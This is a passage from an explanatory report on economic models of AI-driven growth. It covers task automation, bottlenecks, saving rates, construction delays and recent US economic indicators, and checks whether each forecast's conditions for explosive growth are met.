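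The 87 percent figure depends heavily on the AI tool's judgements. If automation was half as fast as the tool reported, the minimum gap between the improvement of machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, too small to support the result. The tool may also have counted tasks as automated when machines only helped with them. Jones and Tonetti describe this step as a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times. The loss also depends on the elasticity, ranging from 57 percent at an elasticity of 0.1 to 134 percent at 0.5, where productivity would have fallen. In their January 2026 version, ten weeks before the March one, the gap was at least 5 points and essentially all growth would have been lost.

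### Two projections from the same model

Jones and Tonetti added research to their model to project future growth. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They set λ at 1 and β at 3, so the returns to research (λ/β) are one third, close to the US estimate.

The strength of this loop depends on a number they call Φ (phi), the percentage by which output per worker eventually rises after a 1 percent rise in total output. If it is below one, growth settles at

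long-run growth per person = Φ × (population growth) / (1 − Φ)

and if it is above one, growth becomes explosive.

Their first projection continues the historical pattern. Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business, and Φ is 0.95. Growth per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth. With a population growing by 1 percent a year, the formula gives long-run growth of 19 percent, but the economy takes far longer than a century to reach that rate. The long-run rate also depends heavily on Φ, since a value of 0.90 would give 9 percent and any value above one would give explosive growth.

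In the second projection, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Φ is then about 2. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. The 2060 date assumes an economy that has already sped up, because the simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the historical US rate. Slides for Charles Jones's May 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* include a faster version in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

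Jones and Tonetti ran each projection three times, with different assumptions about whether machines ever take over the last few tasks. In the slow projection, the choice of assumption makes no visible difference for 75 years. In the fast one, it determines whether income becomes infinite. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, income stays finite and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

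### Criticism of the slow projection

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) calls the historical accounting very reasonable but doubts that the model describes AI. Coey suggested five changes in response to the January version, in which output in 2040 was only 4 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth.

The first objection is that the model assumes every discovery improves machines at all tasks by the same percentage, when research can be directed at particular tasks. As automated tasks become cheap, the economy spends a growing share of its income on the remaining ones, so whoever automates one of those earns more, just as higher oil prices rewarded energy-saving research. But firms have always had a reason to automate their most expensive work, and the historical rate of 1.7 percent already includes the effect of that incentive, which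 weakens the objection.

Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves everything else. The network model of Davidson and colleagues can represent this. Another suggestion is to add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model a digital worker is simply a machine, so adding them would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that other machines cannot.

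The last two suggestions are that AI might change λ and β themselves, by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and that machines may make people more productive at the remaining tasks instead of replacing them. Coey offers these as extensions for others to build, and concedes that the evidence for AI changing research in this way is still anecdotal.

The March version followed less than three weeks later. It contains the computer-industry projection, which partly answers Coey's broader complaint that data from past decades don't cover what has happened since about 2021. The model still has only one stock of ideas and doesn't allow research to be directed at bottlenecks.

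### Bottlenecks within research

If AI sped up research enough, researchers could find ways to automate the remaining tasks in production, but research also has tasks that need people. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the task model to a laboratory with a fixed budget, where machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. To develop a cancer drug, for example, researchers have to find the mutation behind the disease, work out the structure of a protein, find a compound that disrupts it, and test the compound on cells, animals and people. Even if AI could work out the protein's structure perfectly, the tests would be as slow as before.

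In this model, a small improvement in machines speeds up research in proportion to the machines' share of research spending. If a laboratory spends a fifth of its budget on machines, AI that is 10 percent more productive speeds up its research by 2 percent. Each further improvement speeds up research by less, because the laboratory needs to spend less on machines and more of its budget goes to the people who do everything else.

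Even infinitely good machines have a limited effect if they do only the tasks that machines do now. The laboratory could then spend its entire budget on people, and by Benjamin Jones's equation research would speed up by a factor of

(1/(people's share of spending))^(1/(1−ε))

If people account for 80 percent of spending and the elasticity is one half, research becomes 1.6 times as fast. The effect is much larger when machines take over new tasks. If infinitely good machines do half of the tasks in a field where people used to do everything, research becomes four times as fast, and if they do 90 percent, it becomes a hundred times as fast, as in the production example. These are the immediate effects, before ideas get harder to find. Benjamin Jones adds that the economy then faces "double bottlenecks", because new ideas raise output only through production, where other tasks limit the gains.

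Growth can still become explosive despite such bottlenecks, as Davidson and colleagues found, if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. To see how fast that is, suppose that each 1 percent improvement in technology lets machines take over m percent of the remaining research tasks. With a fixed number of researchers and unlimited machine output on automated tasks, research effort is proportional to A^(m/(1−ε)). Putting this into the research equation gives

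growth rate of A ∝ A^(λm/(1−ε) − β)

so growth is hyperbolic if

(λ/β) × m/(1−ε) > 1

This result holds even though some research tasks always need people, because the number of those tasks shrinks faster than ideas get harder to find.

With returns of one third and an elasticity of 0.3, m has to exceed 2.1. Jones and Tonetti's two projections suggest where the actual value might lie. In both, ideas initially grow by 1 percent a year. Machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year in the slow projection, so m is 1.7, which is below the threshold. They take over about 4 percent a year in the fast one, so m is about 4, well above the threshold. Davidson and colleagues and the more cautious economists can therefore agree about how bottlenecks work but expect opposite outcomes, because they expect machines to take over tasks at different speeds.

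### Services that people want from people

Some work may stay human because customers prefer a person to do it, even if machines could do it well. Charles Jones mentions art, music and sport. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably still comfort dementia patients at night and run kindergarten classes for decades. Part of the value of such work may lie in having a person there.

If such services are complements to everything else, they become a permanent bottleneck. Suppose 5 percent of tasks always need people. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, unlimited machine output on the other 95 percent raises total output by a factor of 3.6 if workers stay in their current tasks, or 72 if they all move into the remaining services. After that, output grows only as fast as the services do. Labour's share of income rises towards 100 percent, the opposite of what happens when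 machines can replace people completely.

The amount of human service people can have is also limited, because they cannot, on average, receive more hours of one-to-one care or teaching than they work. But millions of people can watch one concert or match, so demand for human performers would be a weaker bottleneck than demand for human nurses.

A preference for services performed by people would slow growth in the value of consumption more than growth in the production of machines, because mines, chip factories and laboratories can expand without services such as kindergarten teaching. If families spent 90 percent of their income on human services that did not grow, and their consumption of machine-made goods doubled in a year, measured consumption would rise by only 10 percent.

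The strength of this preference is hard to predict, and tastes could change as people get used to machines or as a human nurse comes to cost many times as much as a robot. In Hanson's model, where the elasticity is one, the preference slows growth without capping it, because more machine-made goods can always make up for limited human services.

### Whether the elasticity, the pace or the last task matters most

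Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below one. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.3 from an analysis of many earlier studies, and estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 from two newer studies. These estimates cover capital and labour as a whole, so they include the substitution that occurs when firms respond to higher wages by giving machines new tasks. The elasticity between tasks should therefore be lower, which is why Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

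Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below one would produce a decline, but this one is surprisingly small. If computers had kept doing the same tasks, and the output of those tasks had risen just tenfold relative to the economy, an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut their share by more than 99 percent. Either computers kept taking over new tasks or the elasticity is closer to one, and the income share alone is not enough to tell which.

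None of these estimates comes from an economy in which machines did some tasks almost without limit. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters. The first two columns of results repeat the example in which machines take over 90 percent of tasks. The last column shows how quickly machines would have to halve the number of remaining tasks to keep output per worker growing by 30 percent a year if people did not improve.

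| Elasticity between tasks | Output if workers stay | Output if workers move | Remaining tasks must halve every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 18 times | 3.3 years |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 3.8 years |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times | 5.3 years |
| 0.7 | 215 times | 2,150 times | 8.8 years |

The elasticity greatly changes the value of a given amount of automation, but it has much less effect on how fast automation must be for explosive growth. The halving time of the remaining tasks has been about 41 years since 1950. For explosive growth, they would have to halve several times faster than that at any elasticity in the table.

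The pace also matters more for whether growth accelerates without limit. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for Φ in terms of the pace and the elasticity:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + p/(1−ε)) / 3%

where 0.5 percent is the rate at which people improve and 3 percent is the initial growth of total output. If p is 4 percent, Φ is at least 1.5 however low the elasticity is. If p is 1.7 percent, Φ exceeds one only when the elasticity is above 0.32. The elasticity therefore decides the outcome at the historical pace, where any acceleration would be very slow, and stops being decisive if automation is a little over twice as fast.

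Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Charles Jones to pace. The blog predicts robots that can do general work as well as people by about 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, and interprets Jones's slow projection as putting such robots in the 2040s or later. Its evidence is the rapid improvement of AI on cognitive tasks, which it expects to carry over to physical ones. The improvement on cognitive tasks is well established, but the extension to physical tasks is a forecast, and the bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti list are mostly physical or personal work.

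Whether machines eventually do every task matters little unless automation is fast. At an elasticity of 0.3, an economy that automated quickly enough to grow by 30 percent a year would reduce the share of tasks that still need people from 19 percent to 3 percent in ten years. If people always had to do that last 3 percent, explosive growth would end at that point, with output per worker up about 14-fold.

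## Simulations of how fast growth could rise, and the role of saving

The condition for accelerating growth, α + λ/β > 1, does not determine when growth would accelerate. To simulate growth over time, economists must also assume how quickly AI takes over work, how much of its output the economy invests, and how long new machines and factories take to build. Depending on these assumptions, the simulated effect of AI ranges from less than half a percentage point of extra growth by 2030 to infinite output within about six years.

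### Infinite output in six years

In the fastest simulation, by Davidson and colleagues, output becomes infinite in about six years when AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. Software drives this result because better software makes AI researchers more productive without anyone having to build anything physical.

On the estimates of returns to research given earlier, the total is close to 1, the threshold for acceleration. With this much automation, returns of 1 in software and 5 in chips give a total of 1.28. But returns of 0.83 in software, the estimate from computer chess, and 2.5 in chips give 0.98, and growth does not accelerate without limit. The six years also start when AI can do all software research, a date the simulation does not establish.

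### A third more output by 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, calculates paths for the US economy up to 2030 using a task model with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. In the model, AI can do or assist with cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs) but has no direct effect on jobs such as construction. Workers who lose cognitive jobs must spend time searching for other work.

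Three scenarios differ in how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity in each task, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. Output in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year, half the 30 percent that counts as explosive. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while other wages are 34 percent higher.

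Korinek and colleagues do not attach probabilities to the scenarios. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and the median answers gave a result close to the substantial scenario.

Even in the extreme scenario, automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030. One reason is that AI speeds up only the cognitive part of research, so physical tasks such as running experiments limit the overall pace. Another is that a rise in research effort takes years to have much effect on the level of technology. Suppose technology is improving by 1 percent a year, λ is 1 and β is 3. If AI gradually raises research effort by 30 percent over four years, technology ends up about 0.6 percent better than it would have been. A gradual doubling of effort adds 1.9 percent.

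Korinek and colleagues call these effects "likely a lower bound" because research in their model does not help AI take over more tasks, so growth cannot reinforce itself as it does in the six-year simulation. The model also excludes rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

Growth of 15 percent could not last long under these assumptions. Jones and Tonetti take cognitive work to be a third of output. With that share and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by at most 125 percent, and only if everyone who lost a cognitive job moved into the remaining work. Output in the extreme scenario would reach that limit four or five years after 2030. Growth could then stay high only if machines also took over physical work.

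The economist Anton Korinek worked on both the six-year simulation and the scenarios for 2030, so the difference in their results is not due to one group of economists being more optimistic than another. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could trigger a growth explosion within three years. The scenarios for 2030 leave out the feedback that would cause such an explosion, so they do not contradict his warning.

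### How much a planner would invest in AI

Unlike these two models, Epoch AI's GATE model explains how people decide what to save. In GATE, computing power and better software determine how many tasks AI can do, and automation raises output. A planner who cares about people's consumption now and in the future decides how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, software research and other capital.

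With the default settings, the planner would have invested tens of trillions of dollars in AI immediately in 2025, many times what companies were spending, because the work that AI might do is so valuable. Labour receives about 60 percent of income, so having machines that could do all labour cheaply one year sooner would be worth at least 60 percent of a year's output. Spending an extra quarter of a year's output to achieve this would return more than twice the amount spent.

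Companies have good reasons to spend less than the planner. Investors can't be sure, as the planner is, that enough computing will eventually automate the work. If they see a one in four chance of success, the expected gain in the example falls from 60 to 15 percent of a year's output, which no longer covers the cost. Companies would also lose much of the gain to customers through competition and copying. The large figure is therefore better evidence of how valuable full automation would be than of how much anyone will invest in it.

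### Why saving need not collapse as growth speeds up

Most of the calculations so far have held the saving rate fixed. But people who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, and if saving fell far enough, the economy would stop building machines. Trammell and Korinek consider how households decide how much to save, and argue that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

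The standard equation for that decision is

growth rate of consumption = (r − ρ)/η

where r is the return on saving and ρ (rho) measures impatience, the rate at which households discount the future. The last term, η (eta), measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value: when consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of a little more falls by η percent. A high η makes people reluctant to give up consumption today for more when they are already rich.

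Fast growth makes extra consumption in the future less valuable, but the more productive machines that cause the growth also raise the return on saving. In the simplest machine economy, output is A times the stock of machines, and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, so the return on saving, r, is A − δ. If people discount future wellbeing at rate ρ, and the value of extra consumption falls by about η% for each 1% rise in consumption, then growth is g = (A − δ − ρ)/η. The saving rate needed to produce this growth is (g + δ)/A, which approaches 1/η rather than zero as A rises.

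The same reasoning applies when research is automated and growth is hyperbolic. As output approaches infinity, depreciation and impatience become negligible and r approaches α times Y/K. Output and consumption then both grow at αY/(ηK), while the stock of machines grows at sY/K, where s is the saving rate. Dividing the second rate by the first and solving for s gives

s = (α/η) × (growth rate of K) / (growth rate of Y)

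With the values used earlier for an economy that automates both production and research (α of 0.95, λ of 1 and β of 3.1), machines eventually grow 83 percent as fast as output. The saving rate therefore settles at 0.79/η.

The table's columns for fixed technology use an A of one third, roughly today's value, with depreciation of 5 percent and impatience of 2 percent.

| η | Growth with fixed technology | Saving rate with fixed technology | Saving rate as output approaches infinity |
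|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% | 79% |
| 2 | 13% | 55% | 39% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 35% | 20% |

Even with η at 4, households keep saving about as much as Americans do today, and growth still accelerates. This result depends on η staying constant however rich people become. If η rises with consumption, because people eventually have nearly everything they want, the saving rate can fall towards zero. Nobody has observed how people save when their income doubles every year or two, so assuming a constant η goes well beyond the evidence.

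### When the saving rate decides the growth rate

The table also shows that the response of saving can affect growth as much as the technology does. With η at 2 and technology fixed, saving rises from 23 to 55 percent and the economy grows by 13 percent a year. If saving stayed at 23 percent, growth would be only 2.7 percent.

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania and author of the working paper *Saving for the Machines* (2026), found a similar gap when he simulated automation in the United States. With the same path of technology, growth reaches 11.7 percent a year if households choose their saving optimally, and 2.2 percent if saving stays at 23 percent, the model's value for the United States in 2025. These figures come from EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), which draws on an excerpt of the research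 published in October.

This does not conflict with the argument of Trammell and Korinek, who ask whether saving would fall far enough to stop an acceleration. In Fernández-Villaverde's simulation, fast growth requires a large rise in saving, which occurs mainly because automation shifts income towards the owners of capital. The return on saving also jumps. According to EconoTimes, the simulated yield on ten-year bonds after inflation rises from 5.1 to 13.6 percent when automation begins. The starting yield in the model is well above the actual yield, which was 2.77 percent on 20 October.

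Saving might not rise so far if governments support the households that lose out. In the same simulation, households that spend all their income lose the equivalent of two-fifths to two-thirds of their consumption. Fernández-Villaverde estimates that keeping their consumption on its earlier trend for a time would cost up to a fifth of GDP. If a government raised that money from income that owners would otherwise have saved, growth would slow considerably. In the simple economy with η at 2, cutting the saving rate from 55 to 35 percent halves growth to 6.5 percent. A tax on owners' consumption would avoid most of this slowdown.

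### Who does the saving

The saving equation above assumes a single household that lives for ever and receives all income, so it leaves out the effect of income moving from workers to owners. Suppose workers save 10 percent of their income and owners save 35 percent. With a labour share of 60 percent, the economy saves 20 percent of its income. If the labour share falls to zero, it saves 35 percent, even though neither group's saving rate has changed. If each machine produces output worth its own price every year and 5 percent of machines wear out annually, the rise in saving alone doubles growth from 15 to 30 percent a year.

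Assumptions about saving can also lower growth. Jeffrey Sachs and colleagues use a model in which people work and save when young, then spend everything when old, including the large returns on their machines. All saving therefore comes out of wages. This assumption stops growth completely in the economy where machines and workers are interchangeable, because wages there stay constant and each generation of workers can buy only the same number of machines as the last, however productive the machines are.

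That result is too extreme for a real economy, because companies reinvest profits and wealthy people leave estates. But it shows that the argument for continued saving depends on owners who care about the distant future, or at least on companies that keep some of their earnings.

Saving can also rise at first and fall later. In *Robots Are Us* (2015), a technology boom raises the pay of people who write software. They save part of it, which adds to the capital stock and strengthens the boom. As usable software accumulates, employers need fewer people to write more, and the boom turns into a bust. An early rise in saving would therefore not prove that saving could sustain a fully automated economy.

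*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when income from machines alone provides enough saving to maintain and extend automation, a point it calls breakaway. In the simple machine economy, the owners' saving rate times A has to exceed δ. If A is one third and machines wear out at 5 percent a year, owners need to save more than 15 percent of their income. If machines last only three years, as AI chips might, owners would have to save all their income just to replace them. An economy of short-lived machines can therefore grow without workers' savings only if the machines earn back their purchase price quickly.

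Households also can't respond to high returns unless they receive them. In the model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), some of the profit from automation goes to owners outside the country's households, so households earn a lower return on their savings than the machines generate. People can also save more as a precaution against losing their jobs. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes another model, in which people save heavily because they do not know whether an AI boom will come, and interest rates rise only moderately.

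### Whether owners would have a reason to invest

Saving leads to new machines only if somebody expects to use what the machines make. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* gives the example of an island whose owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts each. Once machines do all the fishing and picking, the workers have no income and buy nothing. The owners want 200 units in total, but their machines could produce 10,000, so they build no more machines and leave most of the existing ones idle, and output falls.

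This is an extreme case of η rising with consumption, since the owners place no value on an eleventh fish. They must also want no new products, no larger projects and nothing for anyone else. Real demand is unlikely to stop so abruptly, though it could grow slowly if new products did not keep up.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas count this among several obstacles to fast growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they show that a slightly extended Solow model can produce a growth explosion with innocuous-looking numbers. They then list five assumptions behind such predictions:

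- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on automated goods.
- Customers buy the extra output and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep improving very fast, but doubt that all five will hold. They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking first about how much richer people will be. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income in 15 years, while 16.6 percent raises it tenfold.

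Growth theory does not require the last assumption, because automating production alone can produce double-digit growth if machines are cheap enough. The assumptions of fast automation and continued demand are harder to drop.

### Time to build machines, power plants and factories

Money invested today becomes useful only when the project is finished. A data centre may take a year or two, a chip factory several years and a nuclear power plant often a decade. The longest delay can matter most, since a data centre can't run without electricity.

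Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that delays of a few years cut growth to roughly 60 percent of its original rate applies to an economy that would otherwise grow by 30 percent. The loss depends on how fast the economy is growing. Machines that come into use today were paid for out of the output of an earlier year, when the economy was smaller. If D is the average delay in years and some projects finish much sooner than others, growth g is related to g₀, the rate without delays, by

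g × (1 + D g) = g₀

| Growth without delays | Average delay of 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| 30% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| 100% | 62% | 43% | 33% |

A three-year delay cuts growth of 5 percent by about a tenth, growth of 30 percent by over a third and growth of 100 percent by more than half. To grow by 30 percent despite an average delay of six years, an economy would need machines and a saving rate that could support growth of 84 percent without the delay.

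Delays therefore weaken the fastest forecasts most, but they do not rule out explosive growth. Investors can also order power plants in advance if they expect the demand and are willing to wait for a return. Robots might shorten construction, but more workers would not speed up the permits and safety tests that cause some of the delays.

The six-year simulation is especially sensitive to hardware delays. Chip makers could finish only one or two rounds of new factories in six years, so most of the early acceleration would have to come from better software on existing chips and from improved chip designs that existing factories could make. A shortage of chips for experiments might slow these improvements too.

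### Why the results differ so much

| Model | What AI automates | Saving and investment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors | Not the main driver | Infinite output within about six years |
| GATE | More tasks as computing and software improve | Chosen by a planner | Tens of trillions of dollars of AI investment at the start |
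| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | Capital responds at a fixed rate | Growth of 15 percent in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Much less cognitive work | Capital responds at a fixed rate | Output 1.6 percent higher in 2030 |
| Fernández-Villaverde, optimal saving | A set path of automation | Saving rises | Growth of 11.7 percent |
| Fernández-Villaverde, fixed saving | The same path | 23 percent | Growth of 2.2 percent |

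The results measure different things over different periods, but two of the models allow cleaner comparisons because each changes one group of assumptions and keeps the rest the same. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, the gain in output varies by a factor of 20 depending on the assumptions about AI's abilities and use. In Fernández-Villaverde's simulation, growth varies by a factor of about five depending on how saving responds.

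Saving has such a large effect in that simulation only because machines can already replace much of the workforce. In an economy that still needs people for most work, diminishing returns would eventually cancel the effect of a higher saving rate on growth. Construction delays cut growth by about a third to a half in the cases that matter most. The differences between the growth projections therefore come mostly from how fast and how far automation proceeds, including whether automated research helps machines take over more work. That feedback is strong enough to produce infinite output in the model of Davidson and colleagues. It is absent from the scenarios for 2030, and in Jones and Tonetti's slow projection it is too weak to overcome the limit that the remaining human tasks place on growth.

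## What current economic data and forecasts show

If growth were about to accelerate because machines could replace workers, other parts of the economy should change first. For example, the owners of machines would receive a larger share of national income, and computers would make up more of the capital stock. Economists have looked for these signs mainly in US statistics and have found few so far. They disagree about how much they can infer from this about the next ten years.

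### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether improving information technology could "cross some boundary, after which economic growth will rise rapidly". The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between workers and information capital (computers, software and similar equipment), which keeps getting cheaper. In a competitive economy,

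growth of (capital income / labour income) = (elasticity − 1) × (rate at which capital gets cheaper relative to labour)

Cheaper machines earn a rising share of income and speed up growth only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is above one. If it is below one, their share shrinks and they matter less and less for growth. If the elasticity is 1.25 and machines become 10 percent cheaper each year relative to workers, capital income rises by 2.5 percent a year relative to labour income. At that rate, capital's share of income would go from 40 to 80 percent in about 72 years.

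Nordhaus derived six tests from this kind of model and applied them to the United States.

| Measure | Expected before an acceleration | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Rises | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rising by about 0.5 percentage points a year |
| Price of capital goods | Falls ever faster | Falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital stock relative to output | Rises rapidly | Falling slowly |
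| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing |

Only the two rising shares pointed towards an acceleration, and at the rates Nordhaus observed, both would take about a century or more to reach that point. Nordhaus also tested whether consumers spend more of their income on the goods that get cheaper fastest, and found that they do not. He concluded that a singularity, his term for such an acceleration, was not near.

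The hundred-year figures are based on the assumption that machines will replace workers no more easily than they did in the past. If AI raised the elasticity in the example from 1.25 to 2, the time would fall from 72 years to 18.

Two of the tests could also fail during a real acceleration. Wages might stagnate or fall once machines could do any job. Capital could fall relative to output, because machines that support fast growth have to produce a lot relative to their price. In the simple machine economy that grows by 25 percent a year, capital is worth one year of output, compared with about three years today. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators that builds on Nordhaus's work, leaves out the capital-output ratio because the ratio could move in either direction.

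Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum debated the tests in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*. One thought the data covered too short a period and the model's assumptions were too strong for the tests to be more trustworthy than Roodman's projection, in which output reaches infinity around 2047. That reader still expected a delay of at least 20 to 40 years beyond that date, because fast acceleration tends to follow fast acceleration and recent decades have had none.

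### The same tests since 2021

In the September 2025 version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek report that extending Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 does not change his conclusions. Capital and labour are still complements, growth is not rising, and computers' share of the capital stock is not rising sharply. Capital's share of income has risen modestly at most, and other causes can easily explain any such rise.

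In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab also saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. It rated six of its 12 indicators as neutral, including growth in output, productivity and energy use. It rated four as mild evidence of a transformation, including real interest rates and electricity generation, and two as strong evidence, namely capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets.

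An indicator that has risen steadily since before 2010 can earn a strong rating without speeding up. The lab estimates each indicator's level in 2010, simulates how far the indicator could have drifted from that level by chance, and calls a reading strong evidence if it exceeds 95 percent of the simulations. According to the lab, both indicators rated strong are continuing long upward trends.

### US growth, productivity and the labour share

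US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment contributed most of the pickup. But quarterly growth is erratic. It was 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

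Productivity, measured as output per hour, also rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It rose 2.4 percent over the whole year. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous twelve years but almost the same as the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. The improvement began before AI could do much useful work, so AI cannot explain all of it.

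Workers received 52.7 percent of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) treats a falling labour share as the surest sign that firms are adopting AI agents. It argues that the labour share stays constant when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, so a fall suggests that machines have become better substitutes for workers.

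But the labour share was falling long before AI agents existed, and it also falls when companies raise their profit margins. Profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7 percent over the year to the third quarter. The labour share is also falling more slowly than it would under full automation. In the economy that grows by 25 percent a year, it drops from 60 to 16 percent within five years. The non-labour share is now 47.3 percent. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a year, it would take about 41 years to reach 68 percent, the value of α above which automated research makes growth accelerate.

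Official figures may miss some of AI's contribution. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, while other companies make them abroad. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) finds that the statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, which lowers measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Adding that back would not make recent growth unusual, but Epoch AI warns that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028, which could hide a real change in growth.

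### Computing capacity and who pays for it

AI computing capacity is growing far faster than the economy. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

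Companies have funded the expansion of AI computing capacity largely from established businesses such as advertising, online retail and software, so it only resembles the reinvestment loop in the models, in which the output of machines funds more machines. Performance per dollar of AI chips improves by about 49 percent a year, so 2.5-fold annual growth in new capacity requires spending to rise by nearly 70 percent a year. The five largest builders of data centres spent about $380 billion on capital projects in 2025. Research that Windfall Trust summarises puts the figure at $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027.

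In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth then depends on borrowing, outside investors or AI earning much more than it does now. If spending rose by only 5 percent a year, new capacity would still grow by 56 percent a year as chips improved, rather than 2.5-fold. Whether AI's own revenue can become the source of investment tests the theory more directly than the amount of capacity does.

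### How much AI research AI can do

Automated research is the other half of the loop, and AI has started to contribute to research. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that capital's share of the cost of AI research has risen substantially and at an increasing pace. But that share also rises when researchers use more computing power for their experiments, so the increase does not show that machines are replacing researchers.

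The research group METR found that the length of the tasks AI can handle has been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would take about two and a half years to go from tasks that take a person a day to tasks that take a person a month.

Trammell and Korinek cite a study of 11 groups of occupations, in which scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models. But exposure measures how much of the work AI could speed up, not how much it could do without people.

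The automated share in the growth models also has to include choosing what to study and checking results, so none of these measures is equivalent to it. Even if AI did half of all software research, returns of 1 would contribute only 0.5 to a sum that has to exceed 1. AI would also have to do more than 10 percent of chip research to make up the difference.

### Robots and the people who make machines

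Robots are further from replacing people than software is. Trammell and Korinek write that robotics is still advancing, but more slowly than automation of cognitive tasks. Even small error rates matter on a production line. A robot that handled one part a minute and failed 4 percent of the time would need help more than twice an hour.

Growth could take off once machines can make more machines without human help, so changes in the industries that produce chips, data centres and robots are more informative than changes in the whole economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks how spending on these products is divided between workers and owners of capital along the supply chain. Suppose a server costs $100, and its maker pays $30 in wages, keeps $20 for the owners of its machines and spends $50 on parts. If the parts supplier pays $20 to workers and $30 to owners, capital's total share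 is half the price of the server. That share would be 100 percent if machines could be made without any human work.

The share has been flat or slightly falling for electronics. The highest share in any industry is also flat, and below its peak from earlier in the century. Trammell and Korinek likewise found little sign of a growth explosion in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment. Factories are not shedding workers either. In the year to the third quarter, US manufacturers of durable goods, which include machinery and electronics, increased output by 3.3 percent and hours worked by 1.9 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

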